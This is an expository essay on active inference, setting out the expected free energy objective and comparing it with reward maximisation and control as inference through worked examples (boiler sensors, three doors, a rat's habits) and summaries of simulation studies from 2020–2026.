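Suppose an agent wants to know whether a boiler in another room is on. It thinks the two possibilities equally probable, and it can read one of two sensors. In the current form of the theory, three arrays of probabilities describe this situation:

| Array | Contents | In the boiler example |
|---|---|---|
| A | the probability of each observation, given the hidden state | a sensor that is right 90% of the time reads "on" with probability 0.9 if the boiler is on and 0.1 if it is off |
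| B | the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action | reading a sensor leaves the boiler as it was |
| C | the prior preference for each observation | readings from a sensor that is more pleasant to use have a higher probability |

Notation varies between papers. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) uses lower-case c for preferences and capital C for the prior over policies.

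A and B are ordinary predictions. Applying B to the agent's current belief gives the states the agent expects under a policy π, written q(s | π), and applying A to those states gives the observations it expects, q(o | π). C plays the role that reward plays in Levine's formula. It looks like a third prediction, but it doesn't depend on the policy, and evidence about the boiler doesn't change it.

Variational free energy can't score a policy, because it needs an observation and the future hasn't supplied one yet. The agent therefore averages over the observations and states that it predicts. The expected free energy of a policy, for one future step, is

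G(π) = E[ ln q(s | π) − ln p̃(o, s) ]

where p̃(o, s) is a biased model of the future, in which the agent gets the observations it prefers. To build it, active inference multiplies the preference for an observation by the belief the agent would have after seeing it: p̃(o, s) = C(o) q(s | o, π). Substituting this gives

G(π) = −E[ ln C(o) ] − E[ ln q(s | o, π) − ln q(s | π) ]

The last average is the *expected information gain*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the agent's belief before the observation to its belief afterwards, averaged over the observations it might get. So G is the negative expected log preference minus the expected information gain, and a lower G is better.

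Bayes' rule turns this into another form. The ratio q(s | o, π) / q(s | π) equals P(o | s) / q(o | π), so the information gain is the average of ln P(o | s) − ln q(o | π). Putting that into G and collecting terms gives

G(π) = D[ q(o | π) ‖ C ] + E[ H( P(o | s) ) ]

The divergence, called *risk*, measures how far the agent's predicted observations are from its preferred ones. The other term, *ambiguity*, is the average entropy of the observations when the state is known. An agent that minimises G therefore avoids unwanted observations and situations in which it could learn little about the state from its observations.

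The two forms of G are equal if q(s | o, π) is the exact Bayesian posterior. If the agent's inference is only approximate, the information-gain form leaves out a divergence between the approximate and exact posteriors, as Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley point out in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020).

To turn scores into choices, active inference gives each policy a prior probability:

P(π) ∝ E(π) exp( −G(π) )

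Here E(π) is a separate prior over policies, not an average, and it can represent habits. If it is flat, the formula is the softmax from control as inference, with −G in place of Q. Some versions also multiply G by a precision, the agent's confidence in its beliefs about policies, which works like an inverse temperature. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), a review by Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, lists work that uses this precision to describe dopamine neuron activity.

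Millidge and colleagues reconstruct the argument that Friston and his co-authors gave in 2015 for why low G should make a policy probable. An agent that minimises free energy has beliefs about its own future policies. If it believed that it would choose policies that lead to high free energy, it would act on that belief and would no longer minimise free energy. So the only consistent prior is that it will choose policies that keep future free energy low. The argument assumes that G is the right definition of future free energy.

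### Two sensors on a boiler

One of the agent's sensors is right 90% of the time but is unpleasant to read, with an expected log preference of −1.0. The other is right only 60% of the time but has an expected log preference of −0.8.

Before any reading, the agent's uncertainty about the boiler is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The accurate sensor would reduce this to 0.325, for an information gain of 0.368. The poor sensor would reduce it only to 0.673, for a gain of 0.020. Both forms of G then give the same totals:

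| | Accurate sensor | Poor sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Negative expected log preference | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| Information gain | 0.368 | 0.020 |
| Risk | 0.307 | 0.107 |
| Ambiguity | 0.325 | 0.673 |
| G | 0.632 | 0.780 |
| Probability of choosing it | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The agent is slightly more likely to choose the accurate sensor, even though its preferences favour the poor one. Without the information gain, it would choose the poor sensor with probability 0.55. With the information gain and a precision of 10, it would choose the accurate one with probability 0.81.

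(These log preferences are relative scores. For the preferences over all four possible readings to add up to 1, each reading of the accurate sensor needs a probability of 0.225 and each reading of the poor one 0.275. That adds 0.491 to both values of G and doesn't affect the choice.)

The agent in the example gives up 0.2 nats of preference to find out whether the boiler is on, even though it has no use for the answer, since it isn't going to repair the boiler or turn it off. An agent that maximises reward would give up reward for a reading only if a later choice depended on it. In G, information has value in itself, and one nat of information always counts as much as one nat of log preference.

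The exchange rate makes the sharpness of C important. If the designer doubles both log preferences, to −2.0 and −1.6, their order stays the same, but G becomes 1.632 for the accurate sensor and 1.580 for the poor one, so the agent favours the poor sensor. The claim that active inference balances exploration and exploitation without a tuning parameter is therefore a bit misleading, since the designer sets the balance when choosing how strong the preferences are.

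An agent can also gain information about its model of the world. If it is unsure about the probabilities in A or B, it can choose observations that would help it learn them, and active inference calls the expected gain *novelty*. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues add information gain about the model's structure, meaning which of several hypotheses about the world is right. In their test case, a simulated agent looks at three coloured balls and has to discover the rule that determines the "correct" choice. They describe this as a partial solution because the agent already knows everything about the game except what counts as correct.

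They also claim that "one cannot learn to be curious". They argue that the value of an observation depends on what the agent already believes, which changes as it learns, so no fixed mapping from observations to policies can capture it. The claim is right about an agent that stores a value for each state of the world, but it seems too strong for one that stores values for belief states, because a belief state already represents the agent's uncertainty. Such an agent could learn from reward alone to look before it turns, though only where looking increases its reward.

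In some versions of the theory, C describes preferred hidden states instead of preferred observations, and risk is the divergence between predicted and preferred states. Millidge and colleagues call the two versions mathematically equivalent, but their derivation assumes that the agent would infer the same state from an observation whether it used its ordinary predictions or its preferences as the prior. This assumption often fails. Suppose the agent wants the boiler to be on, with a preference of 0.9, and translates this through A into preferred readings for each sensor. With preferences over states, G is 0.836 for the accurate sensor and 1.184 for the poor one, and the agent chooses the accurate one with probability 0.59. With the corresponding preferences over readings, G is 0.589 and 0.686, and the probability is 0.52. The two versions are therefore different objectives, although they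 rank the sensors in the same order here.

### Is it really the free energy of the future?

Advocates of active inference often present the information term as its main advantage. Reinforcement learning usually adds a bonus for exploration by hand, whereas in active inference curiosity is supposed to follow from minimising free energy. Millidge and colleagues tested this claim by going back to variational free energy and extending it to the future as directly as they could. Their result, which they call the *free energy of the future*, differs from G in one place:

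free energy of the future = E[ ln q(s | o) − ln p̃(o, s) ]
expected free energy = E[ ln q(s | π) − ln p̃(o, s) ]

Variational free energy compares the model with the agent's belief after the observation. The free energy of the future does the same, but G uses the belief from before the observation. G therefore equals the free energy of the future minus the expected information gain, and Millidge and colleagues conclude that the curiosity is "present by construction".

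The difference also affects what minimising G achieves. Variational free energy is an upper bound on surprise, and the free energy of the future is likewise an upper bound on the expected surprise of future observations, measured against the agent's preferences. With exact inference, G is below this expected surprise. For the accurate sensor, G is 0.632 and the expected surprise is 1.0. An agent can therefore lower G by learning more, even if its observations get no closer to the ones it prefers. When inference is poor, G can exceed the expected surprise, but Millidge and colleagues expect this to be rare because the agent is trying to reduce its inference errors and increase its information gain.

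They add that an agent minimising the free energy of the future would explore as little as possible. The algebra does not support this in general. The claim holds if the designer writes the preferences into the biased model's account of how states produce observations, and treats that account as fixed. With the biased model used to derive G, and exact inference, the information gain cancels out of the free energy of the future, leaving only the negative expected log preference. The boiler agent would then be indifferent to information, so it would score the sensors at 1.0 and 0.8 and choose the poor one with probability 0.55. Still, an agent that is indifferent to information leaves the origin of curiosity just as unexplained as one that avoids it.

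Their proposed replacement is the *free energy of the expected future*, the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it would like:

D[ q(o, s | π) ‖ p̃(o, s) ]

This has a clear interpretation, since the agent acts to make its honest forecast match its biased one. It also becomes ordinary variational free energy once an observation has arrived, so, unlike G, it can serve as the single objective for both perception and planning. Millidge and colleagues say it has the same information term as G and suggest it as a "plug-in replacement" for G in many agents.

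In the boiler example, the replacement reverses the agent's choice. It equals G minus the ambiguity, which leaves only the risk, 0.307 for the accurate sensor and 0.107 for the poor one, so the agent chooses the poor sensor with probability 0.55. Millidge and colleagues describe removing the ambiguity as an additional push towards exploration, because the agent no longer avoids states with unpredictable observations. But a noisy sensor's observations are also unpredictable, and in this example the added preference for noise exactly cancels the preference for information. The replacement is therefore better derived than G but can lack the information-seeking that made G attractive.

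Millidge and colleagues don't object to G as a practical objective, and they leave open which quantity, if any, the free-energy principle requires. Their argument covers models with discrete time steps, and they allow that a continuous-time version might justify the information term. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues now trace the form of G to such a version, based on the probabilities of whole paths through time. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021) makes a complaint similar to Millidge's, that G doesn't have the form of a variational free energy and confuses the objective of planning with the method of inference.

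### Curiosity as a prior

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, take the opposite route. They keep the ordinary variational free energy and change the model that goes into it. Besides the preferences, the model gets three *epistemic priors*, each of which supplies one piece of G:

| Prior over | Makes more probable | Piece of G it supplies |
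|---|---|---|
| policies | policies that leave many future states open | the entropy part of risk |
| states | states with predictable observations | ambiguity |
| pairs of observations and states | pairs that teach the agent about unknown parameters | novelty |

The construction works because free energy contains the negative logarithm of every prior. If the prior probability of a state is proportional to exp(−H), where H is the entropy of the observations there, then the free energy gains a term H, which is the ambiguity. The other two priors work in the same way. Nuijten and colleagues prove that the free energy of the enlarged model is

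F = (average of G over policies) + complexity + constant

Complexity is the divergence between the agent's beliefs and its original model. It can't be negative, so F is an upper bound on the average G, up to the constant, and an agent that lowers F lowers that bound.

The proof assumes that the agent's beliefs about observations and parameters depend on the policy only through the states it leads to, and that preferences are over states. Its most unusual assumption is that the priors depend on the agent's own posterior beliefs. Priors are normally set before inference, but here the priors and posteriors depend on each other, so the agent has to search for a pair that is consistent. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2025), in *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization*, did this by updating the two in turn, and warned that the procedure may not converge.

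So the result answers Millidge's objection only in part. It shows that an agent can plan with G by minimising a genuine variational free energy, but not that minimising free energy makes an agent curious, because Nuijten and colleagues, as they say, chose the priors to make G appear. The curiosity now comes from the model's priors instead of the objective, and those priors still need to be justified.

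Lowering F also differs from lowering G, because the agent can reduce F either by changing its policy or by changing its beliefs about what a policy will lead to. Suppose a policy leads to a good state with probability 0.5, the agent's preference for that state is 0.9, and the agent can always see which state it is in. If the agent predicts accurately, the policy contributes a risk of 0.511 and no complexity. If it instead believes the probability is 0.75, risk falls to 0.092 and complexity rises to 0.131, for a total of only 0.223. The same optimistic inference made the gambler in control as inference overrate a long shot. Fixing the predictions to the original model, as Levine does, would remove this optimism, and the probability of a policy would then depend only on G and the ordinary prior over policies.

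Nuijten and colleagues compared three free energies in simulations: one with preferences only, one with the planning correction of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, and one with the epistemic priors. Where they could, they also ran two methods that compute G directly. Standard planning scores fixed sequences of actions, while *sophisticated inference* searches a tree of possible futures and computes how the agent's beliefs would change along each branch. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent succeeded.

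| Method | T-maze | Reactivity maze | DoorKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain free energy | 48 | 0 | 4 |
| With planning correction | 52 | 17 | 89 |
| With epistemic priors | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Standard planning with G | 100 | 61 | too large to run |
| Sophisticated inference | 100 | 94 | too large to run |

In the T-maze, one of two arms holds a reward, and a cue in a side location shows which one. Every agent with an information term visited the cue in every episode, while the plain and corrected agents never did and so had to guess.

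The reactivity maze also has a cue, but after reading it the agent lands in a random place, so it can't know in advance which action will take it to the goal. A safe option gives a third of the full reward. The plain agent took the safe option every time. The agent using standard planning went to the cue in only 66% of episodes, because a fixed sequence of actions can't use what the cue reveals. The agent with epistemic priors represents a rule for how to act in each state, and it always succeeded.

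DoorKey is a larger grid in which the agent sees only the nine squares around it and has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Adding epistemic priors to the planning correction made no difference to the success rate, and the agent took slightly longer, averaging 30.7 steps instead of 27.3. Nuijten and colleagues explain that the agent discovers the key and door simply by moving around.

These results support the claim that epistemic priors are sufficient to make an agent look for information when it needs to. They give less support to the claim that the priors are necessary, because sophisticated inference visited the cue just as reliably without them. The optimisation was also not always reliable. In the T-maze, only one of the learning rates that Nuijten and colleagues tried led to success in every episode, and in some DoorKey runs the free energy rose during the optimisation meant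 to minimise it. They attribute the rise to the epistemic priors, which change as the agent's beliefs change.

*Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the epistemic priors to agents that must learn the parameters of their observation and transition models. It finds that the priors aren't enough for planning with rules that react to each state. The free energy also needs the planning correction. Without that correction, it rewards the agent for acting at random.

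## Preferences compared with rewards in proofs and simulations

An active inference agent has prior preferences where a reinforcement learning agent has rewards, and a short formula turns one into the other. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, define the preference for a state s as

C(s) = exp( βR(s) ) / Σ exp( βR(s′) )

where R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and the sum over all states makes the preferences add up to 1. The number β sets how strongly the agent prefers rewarding states. Taking logarithms gives ln C(s) = βR(s) minus a constant, so a log preference is a reward that someone has rescaled and shifted. The translation also works backward. As Sajid and colleagues note, only the differences between log preferences matter, because adding the same number to all of them changes nothing.

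For the rat at the fork, with rewards of 4 for cheese and 3 for sugar water and β = 1, the preferences are 0.731 for cheese and 0.269 for sugar water. The rat knows where each arm leads, so the expected free energy of an arm is its negative log preference, which is 0.313 for the left arm (cheese) and 1.313 for the right (sugar water). The softmax then gives a 0.731 probability of going left, the same probability that control as inference gave. When the agent can see every state and each action has only one possible result, a prior preference is a reward written in different notation.

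### Three doors

Chance breaks the equivalence. Suppose that on a cold day an agent has to go through one of three doors, which lead to warmth with probability 0.3, 0.8 and 1. Its preferences are 0.9 for warm and 0.1 for cold. It will be able to tell whether it is warm, so there is no ambiguity, and G is the divergence between the outcomes it predicts and the ones it prefers. For the middle door this is

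0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.044

The table shows the same calculation for every door, along with the expected reward when the translation (with β = 1) gives warmth a reward of ln 9 and cold a reward of 0.

| Probability of warmth | Expected reward | Entropy of the outcome | G, preferences 0.9 and 0.1 | G, preferences 0.999 and 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.659 | 0.611 | 1.03 | 4.22 |
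| 0.8 | 1.758 | 0.500 | 0.044 | 0.882 |
| 1 | 2.197 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.001 |

A reward maximiser takes the sure door, while an agent that minimises G takes the door that leaves it warm with probability 0.8. The second agent tries to match its forecast to a distribution in which it is warm 90% of the time, and the divergence from that distribution is larger for a probability of 1 than for 0.8. Active inference calls this divergence "risk", even though the door that minimises it here has an uncertain outcome. An agent that chooses by softmax would take the 0.8 door 43% of the time and the sure door 41%.

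The columns also show where the difference comes from. With the first set of preferences, G equals ln 10 minus the expected reward minus the entropy of the outcome. The middle door loses 0.439 in reward but gains 0.500 in entropy. In the last section's terms, those 0.500 nats are information gain, because an agent that already knows it will be warm learns nothing by going through the door.

The choice switches to the sure door once the preference for warmth passes about 0.924. With sharper preferences of 0.999 for warmth and 0.001 for cold, warmth is worth 6.9 more than cold instead of 2.2, so the entropy is too small to affect the choice and the sure door scores much better.

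Sajid and colleagues accept that one can read a reward function as a log preference, but point out that a reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the best state, while a preference matcher tries to spend time in states in proportion to their prior probability. Preference matching may be a sensible description of an animal that needs some food, some sleep and some company. It seems a poor description of someone choosing a door, since hardly anyone who likes being warm would turn down guaranteed warmth. A defender of active inference can reply that such a person has sharper preferences than 0.9, but then the strength of a preference also determines how much uncertainty the agent will accept, much as it determined how much information counted in the boiler example.

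### Where each theory puts value

Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, trace the difference to where each theory puts value in the generative model. Control as inference encodes value as a likelihood, through the optimality variable, and leaves the model of the world unbiased, whereas active inference encodes value as a prior over observations.

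By Bayes' rule, as in the derivation of G, the log likelihood of an observation and its log prior differ on average by the expected information gain, so an agent with value in its prior gets an information term that an agent with value in its likelihood doesn't. To confirm this, Millidge and colleagues construct a variant of active inference that biases the likelihood instead. The information gain disappears, and the objective becomes identical to that of control as inference in a fully observed problem. The variant has a serious drawback, because its observations now encode value and can no longer provide evidence about hidden states.

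They conclude that active inference supports purposeful exploration, whereas control as inference offers only random exploration through the entropy of the policy. They also say that when states are hidden, control as inference has an ambiguity term that active inference lacks. That depends on how one splits up G, which explicitly contains ambiguity when written as risk plus ambiguity. If preferences are over states, ln C equals the reward, and both agents score fixed sequences of actions without altering the dynamics, the only difference is that G subtracts the entropy of the predicted states from the control-as-inference score. This entropy is also why the agent chose the 0.8 door.

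Other comparisons also find the two theories closely related. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) starts from inference-based control with hidden states and derives a formulation equivalent to active inference. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) treats the two as different ways to implement one symmetry between beliefs and preferences. Millidge and colleagues add that active inference in a fully observed world is the same as both the divergence-minimising control of Kappen and others and state marginal matching, a reinforcement learning method that makes an agent's visits to states follow a target distribution. Since reinforcement learning can also give an agent a distribution to match, the dispute about the doors is really about whether a given task calls for matching or maximising, rather than about which field is right.

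### When an active inference agent maximises reward

Da Costa and colleagues ask when the two aims lead to the same actions. Their standard is *Bellman optimality*, which a rule for choosing actions meets if no other rule has a higher expected total reward from any state at any time. They consider problems with finitely many states and steps, in which the agent knows the reward function and the transition probabilities.

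Da Costa and colleagues let β grow without limit, so that the preference distribution puts all its weight on the states with the highest reward. In this limit, the sequence of actions with the lowest G also has the highest expected reward. If several sequences tie, the agent picks the one that leaves its future states most uncertain, which they describe as keeping options open. For the three doors, any β above about 1.14 is enough to make the agent take the sure door.

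But an agent that reacts to what it observes can do better than the best fixed sequence of actions, as with the rat that could see which side the door was on before it turned. The standard scheme in active inference scores whole sequences of actions, so it undervalues the chance to react, and sharper preferences don't fix that.

Da Costa and colleagues prove that the standard scheme is Bellman optimal when the agent plans one step ahead, and they explain why the guarantee stops there. For longer plans, their proof covers sophisticated inference, which scores an action by assuming that the agent will take the best action in each state it later reaches. In the limit of large β, sophisticated inference becomes backward induction, the textbook method of solving such a problem from its last step to its first, so it is Bellman optimal over any finite number of steps. The results also hold for problems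 with hidden states.

The theorem makes reward maximisation a limiting case of active inference. But active inference loses most of its distinguishing features in that limit, because entropy and information only break ties, and the agent gives up reward for information only if it expects to earn the reward back. The proof therefore can't show that active inference agents both maximise reward and seek information for its own sake. With moderate preferences, an agent can choose a door with less expected reward even when it makes only one choice.

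### Four objectives and three grid worlds

In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten and colleagues express reward maximisation and expected free energy in the same form. They start from a model of the future that multiplies the agent's predictions by its preferences, which are again proportional to the exponential of reward, and take that model's variational free energy. Each kind of planning adds its own entropy terms to this free energy at every step. In the table, H is an entropy, s the present state, a the action, s′ the next state, o the observation made there, and θ whatever the agent doesn't know about its surroundings, such as the layout of a maze.

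| Objective | Terms added at each step |
|---|---|
| Marginal inference | none |
| Cross-entropy planning | + H(a given s) |
| Risk-minimising planning | + H(a given s) − H(s′ given s and a) |
| Planning with the full G | + H(a given s) − H(s′ given s and a) + 2H(o given s′ and θ) − H(o given s′) |

The agent minimises the total, so a term with a plus sign discourages what it measures. Minimising plain free energy favours random actions. The planning correction of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues cancels this effect by adding H(a given s), the entropy of actions given states. Minimising the corrected free energy amounts to maximising expected reward, so cross-entropy planning is planning for reward alone.

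Subtracting the entropy H(s′ given s and a) favours actions with uncertain results. In the three-door problem, minimising cross-entropy selects the sure door, while minimising risk selects the 0.8 door.

The observation terms include two copies of H(o given s′ and θ). One is the ambiguity, and the other minus H(o given s′) is the negative of novelty. Nuijten and colleagues prove that these terms reproduce exactly the epistemic priors of their earlier work. This rewriting turns priors that depended on the agent's own beliefs into explicit parts of one objective. The researchers also confirm that an agent choosing a rule for each state needs the planning correction too.

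To compute the last objective, Nuijten and colleagues represent each of the four entropies with an adjustable auxiliary distribution and update these distributions together with the beliefs. The terms have opposite signs, so the procedure must minimise over some distributions and maximise over others. It isn't guaranteed to converge, and they slow the updates by an amount chosen separately for each method and environment.

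They tested the objectives in three small worlds:

- In *Frozen Lake*, the agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice with two hidden holes, in one of 15 possible layouts. Its sensors report on every cell but become noisier with distance. A scan takes one step and makes all later readings almost perfect.
- In *RockSample*, three rocks lie at known places on a 4 × 4 grid, and each is good or bad with equal probability. Collecting a good rock gives 2, collecting a bad one gives −3, and leaving the grid gives 1. The agent can check a rock, with 75% accuracy from two cells away and full accuracy when it stands on the rock.
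- In *Wumpus World*, the agent looks for gold among four pits and a monster, in one of 25 layouts. A breeze means that there is a pit next to the agent, without showing where. A scan sharpens the readings for one step only.

Each figure in the table below is an average over 1,000 episodes. The fourth row shows the team's earlier scheme of alternating updates, which leaves out novelty.

| Method | Frozen Lake, success (%) | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success (%) |
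|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal inference | 51.9 | 1.00 | 1.2 |
| Reward-only (cross-entropy) planning | 54.5 | 1.00 | 5.5 |
| Risk-minimising planning | 50.0 | 1.00 | 24.0 |
| Earlier epistemic-prior scheme | 95.6 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| Full G | 95.9 | 4.01 | 40.7 |

In Frozen Lake, a scan permanently improves the sensors, so an agent that only avoids ambiguity already has a reason to scan, and the earlier scheme does as well as the full one. Checking a rock only improves the agent's knowledge of that rock. Without novelty, a check has no value, and collecting an unchecked rock loses 0.5 on average, so every method except the full scheme walks straight to the exit in three steps. The full scheme takes 8.56 steps and collects 98.7% of the good rocks. There are 1.5 good rocks on average, so the highest possible average score is 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4, which the full scheme matches with 4.01.

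The reward-only planner ignores the rocks because its policy depends on where it is and not on what it has found out, and because its beliefs about the rocks stay fixed while it plans. No check can change a later action in its plan. By the same arithmetic, a reward maximiser that planned over belief states would check the rocks, since a reading of "good" turns an average loss of 0.5 into a gain of 2, and it could reach an average of 4 as well. RockSample comes from a 2004 paper by Smith and Simmons about a planner of that kind. The experiment is good evidence that an information term can stand in for planning over belief states, which often takes too much computation, but it is no evidence that agents need preferences instead of rewards to look for information.

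In Wumpus World, the full scheme clearly beats the others but still fails in most episodes. The comparison includes no optimal planner, so we can't tell how much of that failure is avoidable. Risk-minimising planning does better than reward-only planning in Wumpus World but has no advantage in Frozen Lake, where moves are also uncertain.

Small grid worlds are useful for this kind of question because a computer can evaluate every part of the model exactly. When two agents differ only in an entropy term, any difference in their scores must come from that term and not from approximation errors. But Nuijten and colleagues gave their agents the exact accuracy of every sensor and a list of possible layouts that always included the true one. Outside a grid world, an agent has to learn such things, and its information terms would be only as good as its model.

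### Soft goals, hard goals and stepping stones

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, kept the objective fixed and varied the preferences, whereas Nuijten and colleagues did the reverse. Their agents had to get from the top left corner of a 3 × 3 grid to the bottom right, and had to learn how each move changed their position. With *hard* goals, nearly all the probability was on one tile. With *soft* goals, tiles nearer the target got more probability. Some agents also had *goal shaping*, meaning a different preference for each time step, so that the preferences traced a path to the target. Ten agents of each kind ran for 200 episodes, and at the start of each episode they could choose among 256 sequences of four moves, six of which reach the target.

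Agents with hard goals and shaping all reached the target in every episode from the eighth onward. Those with soft goals and shaping learned more slowly and still failed occasionally. Without shaping, at least 60% of the agents succeeded in most episodes, but success dropped sharply around episode 50, then recovered. Among these agents, those with hard goals did slightly worse than those with soft goals. But the agents without shaping learned more about the grid and eventually found all six routes.

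Torresan and colleagues attribute the failures to how the divergence treats uncertainty. In an example with nine tiles, the agent's preference is 0.92 for the target and 0.01 for each of the others. A well-practised route to the target spends three steps on non-target tiles, each with a divergence of 4.61, and then arrives, with a divergence of 0.08, for a total of 13.9. If the agent has hardly ever tried a sequence, it expects to be on any of the nine tiles with equal probability. The divergence is then 1.91 at each step and 7.6 in total. Because lower divergence is better, the agent rates the unfamiliar sequence far above the well-practised route to the target.

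If the log preferences were rewards, the known route would score higher, at −13.9 against −16.4. As with the doors, entropy reverses this ranking. Shaping removes the problem because the known route then matches the preference at every step, giving a total of only 0.33.

The unshaped agents didn't do worse because a separate free-energy penalty counted against unfamiliar sequences, and because the agents chose the move with the most total probability over all sequences instead of following the single most probable one. Torresan and colleagues see the effect as an extra drive to explore, and the agents eventually learned where the unfamiliar sequences led. But the effect also means that part of an active inference agent's apparent goal-seeking can come from not knowing where its actions lead.

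They also address whether preferences and rewards differ only in notation, writing that specifying a preference distribution "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function". Hard and soft goals are like sparse and dense rewards, and goal shaping is like reward shaping, which adds small rewards along the way.

Sajid and colleagues resist this, partly because an active inference agent can learn its preferences. They removed the reward from a modified Frozen Lake. The active inference agent still explored to improve its model, as did a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent that used Thompson sampling, but a Q-learning agent didn't. When the active inference agent also learned its preferences, it came to prefer the outcomes it found it could reach. They acknowledge that such an agent might settle in a niche that minimises reward from the point of view of reinforcement learning. Learned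 preferences therefore differ from an ordinary reward function, but the difference isn't obviously an advantage if the agent is meant to cross the lake.

### An agent with no goal at all

If entropy can outweigh a preference, an agent might act on entropy alone. According to the *maximum occupancy principle*, agents have no preferences and only try to keep the variety of their future actions and states as large as possible. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extends the principle to hidden states and compares it with active inference.

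In the version they simulate, the value of a state and belief is

V = ln Σ exp( γ E[V′] )

where the sum runs over actions and E[V′] is the average value of what comes next. This is the soft Bellman equation of control as inference with every reward set to zero and future values discounted. The only thing the agent accumulates is the entropy of its own choices, up to ln 5, or 1.61 nats, per step when it has five actions.

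The simulation takes place on a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Each source may be full or empty, and the agent finds out only by going there. Every step uses a unit of energy, and an agent with no energy can't move again. The maximum occupancy agent gets no reward for eating, but it looks for food because an agent that can't move has no choices left and so can gain no more entropy. It often switches between the two sources, depending on its energy and its beliefs.

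The active inference agent's preferences gave all states the same probability, except for having no energy, which got a low one. The agent mostly stayed around one source. So did an agent that maximised *empowerment*, a measure of how much its actions influence what it will observe.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote explain that a source attracts the active inference agent with both its food and its information. The set-up exaggerates the attraction of the information. Away from the sources, each of the agent's two food sensors gives a random reading, so the ambiguity is 2 ln 2 per step. At a source, one sensor becomes exact and the ambiguity halves. The noise away from the sources gives the agent a reason, unrelated to food, to avoid the middle of the grid. The result also depends on the score the designer gives to having no energy. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote say this score governs the trade-off between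 exploration and caution.

The comparison shows that behaviour can look goal-directed even when the mathematics includes neither a reward nor a preference. Still, the rule that an agent without energy can't move has much the same effect as a strong preference for staying alive.

### Larger agents

None of these simulations from 2025 and 2026 includes a deep reinforcement learning agent, one that learns its values or policy with a large neural network. Nuijten and colleagues compared planners they had programmed themselves, Torresan and colleagues compared active inference agents with each other, and Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared theories of intrinsic motivation, including one they were extending.

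For larger tasks, Da Costa and colleagues list studies in which active inference agents "often (but not always)" collected about as much reward as reinforcement learning agents or more, with a marked advantage in environments that kept changing. Two of the paper's co-authors, Sajid and Smith, led several of these studies. Researchers usually tune their own agent more carefully than the one they compare it with, so results from a neutral team would be stronger evidence.

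Even a neutral benchmark might not settle whether preferences differ from rewards. Torresan and colleagues point out that larger active inference agents commonly receive the environment's reward as an observation and prefer high values of it. The preference in such an agent is the reward by construction, so if the agent beats a deep reinforcement learning agent, the advantage comes from its world model, its planning or its search for information.

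## Habits and foresight under one objective

Translating preferences into rewards doesn't settle how an agent finds its best action. The rat at the fork could look up stored values, or predict where each arm leads and compare the results. Advocates of both theories claim that inference unifies these two kinds of control. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016), in *Active inference and learning*, argue that if habits are a form of model-free learning, then model-free learning develops from planning. Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Control as Hybrid Inference*, treat model-free and model-based control as two ways of doing the same approximate inference.

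The claim that habits and foresight are unified can mean that both optimise the same quantity, that one algorithm produces both, or that the same neurons (or the same parts of a machine) carry out both. A derivation is enough to show a shared objective, and a working program can show a shared algorithm, but showing a shared mechanism in the brain requires neural evidence.

In reinforcement learning, Q-learning and tree search already shared an objective, since both aim at the values that satisfy the Bellman equation. Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, also gave learning and planning a partly shared algorithm. A Dyna agent learns a model of its world, uses the model to imagine steps, and applies the Q-learning update to both imagined and real steps. If the rat that fell ill from cheese imagines turning left once, its model predicts worthless cheese, its stored value for left drops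 below its value for right, and it turns right at its next real visit. With Q-learning alone, it would first have to turn left and find the cheese worthless. The inference theories therefore have to offer something beyond the Bellman equation and Dyna.

### Counting one's own choices

In Friston and colleagues' model, the agent learns E, the prior over policies in the formula E(π) exp(−G(π)), by counting how often it follows each policy. Each policy starts with an initial count, which rises by about one whenever the agent follows it. A policy's prior probability is roughly its count divided by the total for all policies.

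Suppose the counts give habit A a prior of 0.9 and its rival B a prior of 0.1. If planning gives B an expected free energy 2 nats lower than A's, A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.1 × e² = 0.739, so A is still more likely, with a probability of 0.9/1.639 = 0.55. If the difference is 3 nats, B's score rises to 2.009 and B becomes more likely, with a probability of 0.69. The two are equally likely when the difference is ln 9, or about 2.2 nats. The table also shows a stronger habit.

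| Planning advantage of B (nats) | Probability of A, prior 0.9 | Probability of A, prior 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

This is enough to reproduce the effect of long training. If the rat starts with one count for each arm and turns left every time, its prior for left is 0.9 after 8 turns and 0.98 after 48. When the cheese becomes worthless, the right arm is better by 3 units of reward, or 3 nats if one unit equals one nat. The rat then turns left with probability 0.31 after 8 turns of training and 0.71 after 48.

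Friston and colleagues simulated something similar in a T-maze with a cue in its lower arm. Their agent could follow any of ten fixed sequences of moves, or an eleventh policy, the habit, which it learned by observing its own behaviour. The habit specified a next state for each current state, regardless of the time. The food stayed in one arm for 64 trials, and the agent settled into a habit of visiting the cue first, although by then it could have gone straight to the food.

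At trial 48, the researchers changed the agent's preferences so that it preferred a neutral outcome to food. The habit continued and grew stronger with each repetition. But when they made the change after only 16 trials, the agent changed its behavior at once, before experiencing the devalued food.

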